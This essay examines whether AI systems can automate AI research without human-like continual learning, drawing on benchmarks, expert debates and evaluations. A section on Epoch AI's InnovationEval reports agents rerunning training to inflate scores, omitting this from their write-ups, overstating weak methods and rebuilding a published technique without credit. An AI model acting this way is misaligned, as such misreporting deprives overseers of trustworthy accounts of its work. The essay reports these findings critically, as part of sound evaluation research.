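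Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has no human results yet, so the 25.4% is not a fraction of what a person would gain. The figure is also for models from the first half of 2026. In late November, the leaderboard still listed nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

*AhaBench* (2026), another benchmark, supports the same conclusion. Experience in context clearly helped some models, most of all Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 12.57 points higher with it. But every model lost much of its gain when the hints stopped, so the models had relied partly on the hints and not only on lessons they had drawn themselves.

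### Notes and shared memory

An agent can carry lessons beyond its context window by writing notes, and thousands of copies can read the same notes. But the notes leave out whatever the agent did not think to record. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement he had worked hard with it to make, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change.

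The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), thought such problems had ordinary solutions. A programmer who wants to protect odd-looking code adds a comment explaining it, and a model could do the same. He also objected to the saxophone analogy, because a model can look things up in millions of words of notes and write programs to do the hard parts, and its user can return it to the same state for another try. He was confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

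Written memory suits AI research better than it suits music, because most AI research already consists of code, logs and numbers. Even so, two of the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with both notes and a full record did worse with notes.

| Model | Gain with the full record | Gain with the model's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
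| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The Gemini difference is within the margin of error. A more elaborate system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system. Asawa guesses that a model becomes confident in a belief once it has written it down, and that the belief is then harder to revise.

Newer models may use notes better. According to *fable 5 is it agi yet*, a Rift Dispatch newsletter summarising Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5, memory files improved that model's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, if this trend continues, context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If that is right, a company could get much of the benefit of continual learning without a new learning algorithm.

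The most direct evidence about research comes from Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, code and files from problem to problem, and the other started every problem afresh. They recorded the final score on hidden test data, and also averaged the best score so far over the time allowed, which rewards finding good solutions early.

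| Agent | Advantage of memory during the search (points out of 100) | Advantage in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but by 1.2 points at the deadline. Memory helped them reach a first working solution sooner or start from a better one, but there was no general sign that it helped them improve the solution afterwards.

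In another experiment, new agents received only short cards on which earlier agents had summarised their lessons. Compared with cards from unrelated problems, relevant cards improved the first solution for three of four agents but did not reliably improve the final one. A very specific card led Sonnet to settle on a weaker type of forecasting model.

A sceptic can conclude that today's agents rarely turn experience into better research, but the fresh agents also caught up within half an hour, so forgetting set them back little. We can't safely apply either conclusion to a month-long project, where an agent that starts again has far more to rediscover.

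### Frequent retraining

A company can put lessons into a model's weights without much forgetting by retraining the model on the old and new data together. Training on real attempts can preserve skills that nobody could put into words and combine the experience of every copy. But Transformer describes retraining as expensive and slow. Today's training is also so inefficient that it may not pick up a lesson that occurs only a few times.

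In a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo described how retraining could grow into continual learning. Companies would add a training run every week, and eventually every day, on fresh data that includes experience from real work. He called the first version "janky" and expected better methods to replace it. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested to Patel a similar arrangement in which agents do different jobs and a central model absorbs what they learn.

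Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in another reply to Patel that this kind of training resembles human learning. A person notices that something went well or badly, and the brain adjusts. Reinforcement learning works similarly. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree. He thought that simple fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcast tools. He guessed that AI companies had not made this an easy feature because other improvements were worth more to them.

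The faster an AI's copies work, the more work they would do between retraining updates. At the speed in Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 definition, each copy would do a month of human-equivalent work between daily updates, or seven months between weekly ones. During that time, the copies would depend on their contexts and notes.

### Distilling context into weights

Distillation moves lessons from the context into the weights without repeating the whole training process. In one version, a copy of the model with a project's records in its context answers many questions about the work. Training then adjusts the weights until a copy without the records gives the same answers.

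This preserves what the model understood from the records and frees the context for new material. It loses whatever the questions did not cover, and it cannot teach the model anything it did not understand while reading. Changing the weights can still damage older skills. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* addressed this problem with a "sleep" phase, in which a language model absorbs new facts while limiting what it forgets.

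Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights. Asawa expects such methods to work best in the long run, but doubts that many existing ones could handle realistic tasks. He suspects that the weights of today's models may be poorly suited to absorbing anything new. He would start from scratch and teach a model how to learn before giving it knowledge. If he is right, good continual learning needs a radical improvement, which would support the sceptics' third premise but leave open whether an AI researcher needs continual learning that good.

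### Could other strengths make up for weak learning?

None of these substitutes matches a good employee's ability to learn on the job. But an AI company might not need one that does, because its models would have advantages no employee has.

A model has read far more of the research literature than any person, so it has less to learn from experience. It works fast enough to redo work that a person would have to remember. Its copies can also pool their experience. If a lesson takes 1,000 examples to learn and a researcher sees one a month, she will never collect enough. A company with 6,000 copies, each seeing 30 a month because they work 30 times as fast, would collect 6,000 in a day. The company also has to train the model only once to update every copy, whereas a hospital has to train each new doctor for years.

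Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, described an even stronger version in a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He said people imagine that an agent only 0.1% better than every human at AI research would be enough, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of fast copies and the amount of work they did would outweigh every other obstacle.

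Pooling experience helps only with lessons that recur, so six thousand copies can learn no more than one can from something that happens once. Copies with the same weights also tend to make the same mistakes. Patel observed that people vary enormously in ability and that the best contribute a disproportionate share of the value, while the AI models available at any one time are about equally capable. Adding copies of a mediocre model therefore does not produce the occasional brilliant researcher that a large human workforce might include.

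### The lifetime-compute comparison

Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research fully before any AI learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. He thinks companies will make up for this inefficiency by building many practice environments, spending heavily on computing power where feedback is scarce, and using far more data than any person sees.

He compared computing power to show how high a standard human learning efficiency is. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a model learned as much from each experience as a person does, with about as much computation, one training run could give it the learning of 3,300 people. Such a model would be vastly superhuman. A superhuman AI researcher could be much less capable than that, so if learning efficiency improves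 gradually, companies should be able to build one before they reach human efficiency.

At Patel's 200 million words per childhood, 3,300 lifetimes of language come to roughly 670 billion words, and companies already use much more text than that. The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, but even if it is 100 times too low, a training run still covers 33 lifetimes.

The argument depends more on its other assumptions. Greenblatt acknowledges that efficient learning might take much more computation per example, in which case a model could match people without becoming vastly superhuman. Efficiency might also jump instead of rising gradually. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told Patel that the lack of continual learning seemed like a limitation until someone discovers "a magic trick". If that trick comes before a superhuman AI researcher,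 Greenblatt's predicted order is wrong.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that an AI researcher must learn as efficiently as a person. But even if all the assumptions hold, it does not show how much less efficiently than a person a model can learn and still lead research, so a sceptic can accept the argument and still maintain that an AI researcher must learn much better than today's models do.

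### Does the weakest ability set the pace?

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different reason for doubt in the same discussion as O'Neill. He said research gets stuck wherever models are weaker, have worse judgment or cannot check their own work well enough. A researcher does not become 100 times as productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person.

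Computer scientists call the underlying arithmetic Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest continues at its old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the remaining 10%, the project goes only 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times as fast. But a superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job. If its copies cannot do the last 10% at all, extra speed and extra copies gain the company nothing. If they can do it, but only badly, many attempts may still be enough, provided they can tell which attempts succeeded.

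Schulman's reply supports premise 2 only if learning on the job is one of the abilities that hold research back. He named judgment and self-checking instead, and he expects each new model to catch up in some areas. But judgment depends partly on learning on the job, since people develop much of it by seeing how their own projects turn out. Millidge pointed to learning more directly. When asked why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036, he named poor generalisation combined with unsolved continual learning as the default explanation, although he thought it unlikely.

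Weak learning may also matter more now than it did in 2025. Greenblatt argued then that something other than weak learning limited AI on most useful tasks, noting that models could not match a person given three hours for a software task. Rift Dispatch reports that Fable 5 has since completed in one day a software migration that the payments company Stripe had expected to take two months by hand. As models overcome such limits, they can take on projects long enough for learning on the job to make a difference.

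### A surprising result in a month-long project

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether models learn more when the best documents come at the end of training. It plans to train 20 small models in the first week, five medium-sized ones over the next two weeks and a large one in the fourth. The small models learn more with the new order, but on day 12, the first medium-sized model does worse with it.

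This happened because the company shrinks the updates to the weights towards the end of training, and shrinks them more sharply for bigger models. The best documents therefore arrived when the model was hardly learning any more. The right response is to postpone the large model and try the new order with a different schedule of updates.

A human researcher remembers that two of the small models looked odd in the first week, which she had attributed to chance. She checks their settings and finds that both used a sharper schedule than the rest. After three days of analysis and a few more small runs, she changes the plan. She learns from this single case, and from then on she checks the schedule whenever a project involves the order of the data.

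Now suppose that copies of a model do the project. The full record no longer fits in the lead copy's context, so it works from notes, which list the new order as the winner in the first week. The average hides the two odd runs. The lead copy may dismiss the surprise and carry on, much as the models in Asawa and colleagues' tests stuck to early beliefs. To guard against this, the company can start 200 more copies, giving the notes to half of them and only the raw logs to the rest. Within an hour, some suspect a software error, some suspect bad luck, and a few find the odd runs and suspect the schedule.

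The copies have done three days of analysis in an hour, but testing each explanation on a medium-sized model still takes days of computing. If most of them wrongly favour the software error, the company may spend a week on the wrong test. Schulman had this kind of weak judgment in mind, and adding copies doesn't fix it if they all share the same bias.

The copies also have to carry the lesson into the next project. They can leave a note about checking the schedule, but later copies may ignore it or apply it where it doesn't belong, as Sonnet did with its card. The next retraining can build the lesson into every copy if the same problem turns up in hundreds of projects, but if it happened only once, later copies have only the note.

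In this project the copies could do without human-like learning, because the crucial clue was in the logs and further training runs could confirm the cause. The person would have the advantage if the clue were an impression that nobody had written down, or if the lesson could be learned from only a few projects a decade. So premise 2 is too strong as a claim about all research, but it could still be true of the parts where evidence goes unrecorded or successes are rare. Those parts could keep AIs from doing all of the best researcher's job, even after they reach parity.

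## Is AI research the kind of work that current training methods teach?

Unrecorded evidence and rare successes would matter less if most AI research gave quick, measurable results, and Patel now argues that it does. His November essay on automating AI research compares the field with mathematics, where AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI can make a lot of progress in both fields through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring areas.

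This is the strongest recent case against premise 2, because it doesn't require models to learn from experience as people do. RLVR already makes models better at tasks whose results a program can check. If AI research consists mainly of such tasks, companies can train models for it much as they did for mathematics. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning could bring language models to expert human performance "given the right feedback loop", though at the time he thought researchers had shown this conclusively only for competitive programming and mathematics.

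### What a program can check

Patel's main example is loss on held-out text, meaning text that a company keeps out of training. Suppose the company wants a better pretraining recipe, which is a combination of architecture, data and settings. It gives an AI agent a fixed budget of computing power, and the agent uses its recipe to train a small model. A program then calculates how badly that model predicts the held-out text:

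L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token xₜ before seeing it. A token adds 0.69 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in 100. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to one, so the model can't do well by giving every token a high probability. Nobody has to judge the result, and the company can use the score as a reward to train the agent that wrote the recipe.

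An agent might cheat by adding the held-out text to the training data, but the company can prevent this by controlling the test. A more serious problem is that the loss measures only prediction. People are bad at predicting text but learn new skills quickly, so a training recipe that helped models learn new skills quickly might not lower the loss.

Patel also proposes tests that would work for any kind of learning system. The most useful is how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, because this measures the ability that sceptics say is missing. The company would need a steady supply of new games, and it would have to record how much the AI practised as well as whether it won. According to Patel, Erdil expects AIs to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store, in 2027, but they might need far more practice than a person does.

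Another of Patel's tests is how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Texts from before then do not include the geometry of curved spaces or the astronomical measurements that Newton's theory could not explain, so an AI might fail for lack of this information. The test would also give researchers little guidance until an AI was close to succeeding. Patel's third suggestion, counting the open mathematical problems an AI can solve, gives much more feedback. But a company could raise that number by making its AI better only at mathematics.

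### What AI has done in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Patel says the AI took 88 hours to solve this Millennium Prize problem.

In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to 76,000.

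People had posed both problems long before. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that asking good questions and opening new fields are deeper parts of mathematics than proof. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach most of the interesting ones before the stars burned out. A mathematician has to find the important questions without going through all the unimportant ones.

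Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this, but he doesn't claim that it can't. There are no good benchmarks for asking questions, so companies also have no good training data or checkable reward for teaching the skill. Models might have picked it up anyway from reading mathematics or learning to prove things. Ord published the essay in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, but those results don't show that AI has the skill, because the AIs worked on questions that mathematicians had already singled out.

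New fields can be hard to find even when they are easy to understand. Ord thinks someone could have explained the central ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono says AI could probably place any question he asked in a particular area of mathematics. But he describes mathematicians at their best as "hallucinating" things beyond the literature and occasionally being right.

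### Recipes and theories

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities that Ord describes. He also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it helps them understand, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains better models, even if nobody fully understands it. Patel says deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. He therefore thinks the equivalent of testing random conjectures one after another would be enormously valuable in AI research.

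This answers the point about new fields well, but the point about questions less well. The number of possible recipes also grows exponentially, and testing each one takes a training run, not a microsecond. A company that tried recipes at random would run out of compute long before it found a good one. Patel's argument therefore holds only if models can pick out promising combinations, though they need not produce a new theory.

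### Could a search have found the transformer earlier?

Patel's example is the transformer, which is also one of the radical improvements that set the threshold for premise 3. Douglas told him that someone could have invented it in mid-2015, two years before Google's researchers did.

At that time, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Training them is slow because each step needs the result of the one before. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system, which let it look back at any word of the original sentence when choosing the next word of the translation. Patel notes that many researchers had recognised before 2017 that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across longer texts.

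The transformer's other main parts appeared over the next two years.

| Date | Part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Attention in translation | Lets the system look back at any word in the original sentence |
| December 2015 | Residual connections | Add each layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
| June 2016 | Attention without recurrence | Compares the words of two sentences to judge whether one follows from the other |
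| July 2016 | Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range |
| June 2017 | The transformer | Combines these parts in layers, with several attention operations side by side |

On these dates, a search that only combined published parts could have found the transformer about 11 months early. To find it in mid-2015, the search would also have had to invent residual connections and layer normalisation, or use substitutes. Rougher versions of both existed by May 2015, so Douglas's two years is possible, but would require a little invention as well as combination.

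A search for the transformer would have had a clear target. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, reports a score of 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. That was more than two points better than any earlier system. Anyone who had tried the right combination would have seen at once that it worked, without understanding why or foreseeing its later uses.

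The experiments also took little compute. The English-to-French model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or 672 GPU-hours. A company with 1,000 GPUs could have tested 1,000 combinations in four weeks with training runs of this size. But suppose researchers in 2016 had 20 techniques that they could each include or leave out. Testing all 1,048,576 combinations would have taken the same company about 80 years. Persistence would therefore have been enough only if something had first narrowed the million possibilities to a few thousand.

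Knowledge of the literature could have helped with that narrowing, and today's models have far more of it than any researcher had in 2016. But the transformer also required someone to remove the recurrent network, which most people then considered central to a language system. A search that kept adding promising techniques to the best existing system could have missed that step. We can't use today's models to test whether they would have made that choice, because their training data includes the result. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text from before mid-2015 and give it the translation task.

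The transformer is therefore good evidence that a radical improvement can come from known parts and a measurable target, but weaker evidence that the search needs little judgment. It is also a single case, which Patel and Douglas chose knowing that the idea had succeeded.

### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it. Once a measure becomes a target, people and machines find ways to raise the score without achieving what it was meant to capture (Goodhart's law). Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that resist this. She argues that much of this is done through the data and practice environments, and that mistakes are hard to fix later.

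Patel replies that good measures already exist and that better learning algorithms tend to improve results on many of them. He cites the transformer, which Google researchers built to beat the best translation systems, and reasoning models, which companies first developed on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Both are now useful in many other fields.

These examples show that a narrow metric can lead to a general advance. But people remember the transformer because it also worked on other tasks, and many methods that beat a benchmark did not. A company can guard against adopting such methods by testing each new recipe on tasks that the agent did not know about while developing it. Someone still has to choose those tasks and replace them as agents learn to exploit them.

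Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public pretraining datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mostly through better methods of filtering text and making synthetic text. Patel points out that human AI researchers can do this work without being experts in any other field, so an automated researcher could do it too.

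That is a good reply for pretraining, but Wu's objection is stronger for post-training, where companies still pay experts in many fields to write examples and marking guides. An AI that could design better filters might not know what a good legal brief or medical diagnosis looks like. But if an AI only has to do AI research, the company's own researchers are the experts and can define many of the measures.

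### When small experiments mislead

Agents can test thousands of ideas only if most of the tests use small models, and the best recipe for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Suppose a company's usual recipe has an avoidable loss of 1.00 in a small training run, meaning the part of the loss that better training could remove. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces it by 10%. A new recipe starts at 0.95 but improves by only 8% each time. After k tenfold increases, the avoidable losses are

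usual recipe: 0.90^k

new recipe: 0.95 × 0.92^k

The new recipe is 5% better in the small test. Its advantage disappears at about 215 times the computing power, and at 10,000 times it is almost 4% worse. If the company rewards an agent only for results in small runs, the agent will learn to produce recipes like this one.

Human researchers have the same problem and deal with it by testing at several sizes. In this example, a run with ten times the computing power would show the lead shrinking from 5% to 3%. The company could reward agents for predicting the results of larger runs, which would make extrapolation a checkable task. But the loss varies by chance from run to run, and a small error in the estimated slope leads to a large error in the prediction after several tenfold increases in computing power.

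The opposite mistake, discarding a radical improvement because it did badly in a small test, is harder to catch. Agents could make it because, as Forethought points out, some new algorithms show their benefits only in large runs. For years, neural networks lost to simpler methods on many tasks, until researchers had enough data and computing power to train larger ones, so a search that always followed the best current score would have dropped them.

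### Research taste

A researcher therefore needs research taste, the ability to judge which ideas deserve a larger run despite a poor first result and which good results not to trust.

Ord's worry that there is no checkable reward for good questions applies less to AI research than to mathematics. A good question in AI research often leads to a better model, and a company can measure the improvement. The difficulty is the amount of compute needed to get each answer. Suppose that a model needs to see the results of 10,000 research decisions to develop good taste. If testing each decision takes one chip for an hour, a company with 1,000 chips can test them all in ten hours. If each test takes 1,000 chips for a month, the same training would occupy a million chips for 300 days.

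RLVR can therefore teach taste in small experiments, but large experiments can't provide nearly that many examples. Companies also have records of their past projects, but these cover only the experiments people chose to run. A model can learn from them which experiments succeeded, but not whether the rejected ideas would have done better.

The sceptics' concern about learning from little data applies to judging large training runs. A senior researcher may have seen only a few dozen, and has to judge the next one from those. A model that needs thousands of examples can't learn to do this from so few runs, but it might carry over judgment from small experiments or the research literature. Nobody knows how well this works, because large runs are too rare for a good test.

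Running more experiments can also partly make up for worse taste. If an agent's ideas are half as likely to work as a top researcher's but it can test ten times as many, it will find five times as many good ones. This holds for cheap experiments. When a company can afford only two or three very large runs a year, choosing badly matters much more, and having thousands of agents does not give it more runs.

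One option is to have AIs run the small experiments while people make the large decisions. This could speed up research enormously, but the AIs would not yet be superhuman AI researchers, because that requires doing the whole job.

### From practice to real projects

A model might also master every practice environment and still do badly at real research. Robotics engineers face a similar problem, called the sim-to-real gap, in which a robot that works in a simulator often fails in the real world. Millidge told Patel that AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment, while a similar gap kept it from doing well at anything else. He thought this unlikely because skills from reinforcement learning already carry over to some other tasks.

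Schulman described a pattern that would fit such a gap. When a new model comes out, people are amazed and think it is general AI, but after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect.

The gap between training and real work should be smaller for AI research than for most jobs. An agent can practise with the same code, data and type of chips that a company uses in its real projects, whereas a robot's simulator only approximates the physical world. Patel's argument also doesn't require skills to carry over to other kinds of work. He accepts that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still can't replace his video editor. He thinks an AI with similarly narrow strengths in AI research would be enough, because the learning algorithms it improved would make later models better at everything.

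But a practice task usually comes with a goal, a budget and a score. In a real project, the researcher has to notice when the goal is wrong or the score no longer measures what matters. A company could build longer environments that leave these judgments to the agent and reward only the final model. Each attempt would take much longer and cost much more, as with training research taste on large runs.

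Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what would happen if AI learned to do this work. Erdil told Patel that their main disagreement is over how likely a software intelligence explosion is, and that there is too little evidence to expect one in the next three years. Kokotajlo expects limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once companies have automated AI research. If he is right, the first AI researchers would still learn less efficiently than people, and premise 2 would be false. Erdil's doubt about the pace does not support premise 2, because an AI could do the whole job of the best researcher and still have too few chips to set off an explosion.

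## How well do today's AI systems do AI research?

If today's training already teaches most of what AI research involves, current models should be able to do some of it without help. So far, models working alone have done badly at inventing new training methods. But Anthropic, where people and models work together, seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

### A test of invention

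In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. An AI agent has to carry out the whole project, which includes thinking of ideas, writing the code, running and analysing the experiments, and deciding when to stop (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

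Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing post-training method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It then compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from January 2026 that neither model had seen.

### How SDPO works

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed SDPO to fix a weakness of RLVR. In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, a model makes several attempts at a problem. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the tokens of each attempt more or less likely, depending on

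advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all the attempts

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so every token in a passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a failing one has −0.25, even if only one line of the program was wrong. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

But a program that checks code can often report more than a pass or a fail. It might name the line that crashed, for example. SDPO adds this feedback to the model's context and has the model reassess its own attempt, token by token. The advantage of each token becomes

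log [ p(token | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | problem, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose a model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that the list should not include n. The model originally gave a probability of 0.8 to the token that caused the mistake. With the feedback in its context, it gives that token a probability of only 0.1, so the advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. The feedback hardly changes the probabilities of most other tokens, so training has little effect on them. If the checker reports only passes and fails, SDPO uses a successful attempt at the same problem in place of written feedback.

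SDPO distills context into weights, using quick in-context learning to speed up the slower learning that changes the weights. On a set of competitive programming problems, a model with eight billion parameters reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the model got no detailed feedback, SDPO's average lead was smaller, at 70.2% to 66.6%.

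By the standard used here, SDPO is a refinement. Hübotter and colleagues can add it to ordinary RLVR software by replacing the formula for the advantage, and its fourfold saving in attempts is tiny compared with the gap between models and people. InnovationEval therefore tests whether AI can produce the kind of improvement that human researchers regularly publish. An AI that fails this test seems unlikely to invent something as significant as the transformer, and it might be unable to do so even if it passes.

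### What the agents produced

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and some of its higher score came from rerunning experiments. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and left out the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

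15% of SDPO's 7.6-point lead on the programming problems would be about one point. An agent can easily get an apparent gain of that size by luck. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the method's true score.

Both agents took advantage of this by repeating almost identical training runs when they stopped making progress and keeping the best results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or that other people had already published the main ideas.

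Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check everything such an agent reports, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The problem would be worse for a company with thousands of agents. If each agent reports its luckiest run, the company will tend to choose the luckiest method instead of the best one, and adding more agents would give it more false discoveries to check.

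### Models that already knew the answer

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was preparing the results. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. They no longer had to think of the idea, but they still couldn't match the original result.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change, which added little to its score, as its main innovation. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model's score also fell short of SDPO's.

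Fable 5.1's decision clearly showed poor research judgment. When a new method does badly at first, either the idea is bad or something is wrong with the code or the settings. Fable 5.1 had strong evidence that the idea was good, because people had already made it work. A good researcher would have looked for a mistake in the code or the settings.

This part of the test is also the most useful for judging premise 2, the claim that weak learning would keep an AI from doing the whole job of the best researcher. A model that already has the right idea needs to learn much less from its own experiments, so if slow learning were the main obstacle, knowing about SDPO should have helped a lot. It did help GPT-6 Astra, but all of the models still had trouble carrying out the idea, and better learning from experience might not fix that. Sceptics can reply that debugging an unfamiliar method is learning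 on the job, since each failed run contains information about what to try next. InnovationEval shows that these models couldn't do the whole job of an AI researcher, but not which missing ability was responsible.

### How much does one failure tell us?

InnovationEval is a harsh test because Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it had worked, and most research projects never produce anything as good. If one in ten human projects with the same budget found an improvement as large as SDPO, an agent exactly as good as those researchers would fail five times in a row 59% of the time. A fairer comparison would give the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours to several human teams that don't know about SDPO.

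The misleading write-ups and the failures of models that already knew about SDPO are more worrying than the failure to invent something equally good, because researchers need some luck to have a new idea but not to report their reruns honestly.

The budget of 3,000 GPU-hours was large enough for a serious project. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions and tool use each took about six hours on four GPUs, so the budget would cover about 125 such runs on similar hardware. But an AI company could use far more computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. A company could run hundreds of such projects at once and have other agents check the results. We can learn little from InnovationEval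 about how well that would work.

A company could also train its models on tasks like this one. Machine-learning researchers publish thousands of papers a year, and any result that a model hasn't seen could become a practice task with a measurable target. If the model made 10,000 attempts at 3,000 GPU-hours each, the experiments would take 30 million GPU-hours, or 12.5 days on 100,000 GPUs. That is expensive, but large AI companies could afford it, and they could start with smaller tasks. Nobody has published such an experiment, but if this training worked, premise 2 would be false even though the models still learned inefficiently.

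Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". But they describe progress as exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. They plan to repeat the test with other innovations.

### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, seems at first to contradict these results. It proposes a hypothesis, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the company submitted three papers by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana AI then withdrew it, as planned.

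The paper tested a training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the penalty didn't work. This suited the workshop, which was about negative results. An honest report of a failed idea can save other researchers time, but a company that wants a better model needs some of its ideas to succeed.

Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana AI's staff chose which three papers to submit. Reviewers mostly judge a paper by its text, without rerunning the experiments. Sol and Fable 5 wrote detailed descriptions of methods that did almost nothing, so a convincing paper is weak evidence of a useful discovery. The AI Scientist showed that a model can go through all the steps of a small research project, which undermines the idea that AI can't do research at all. But premise 2 is about matching the best researchers,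 and an acceptable workshop paper is far below that standard.

### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, has studied how research is going at the AI company Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

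Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team was very uncertain about the exact figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

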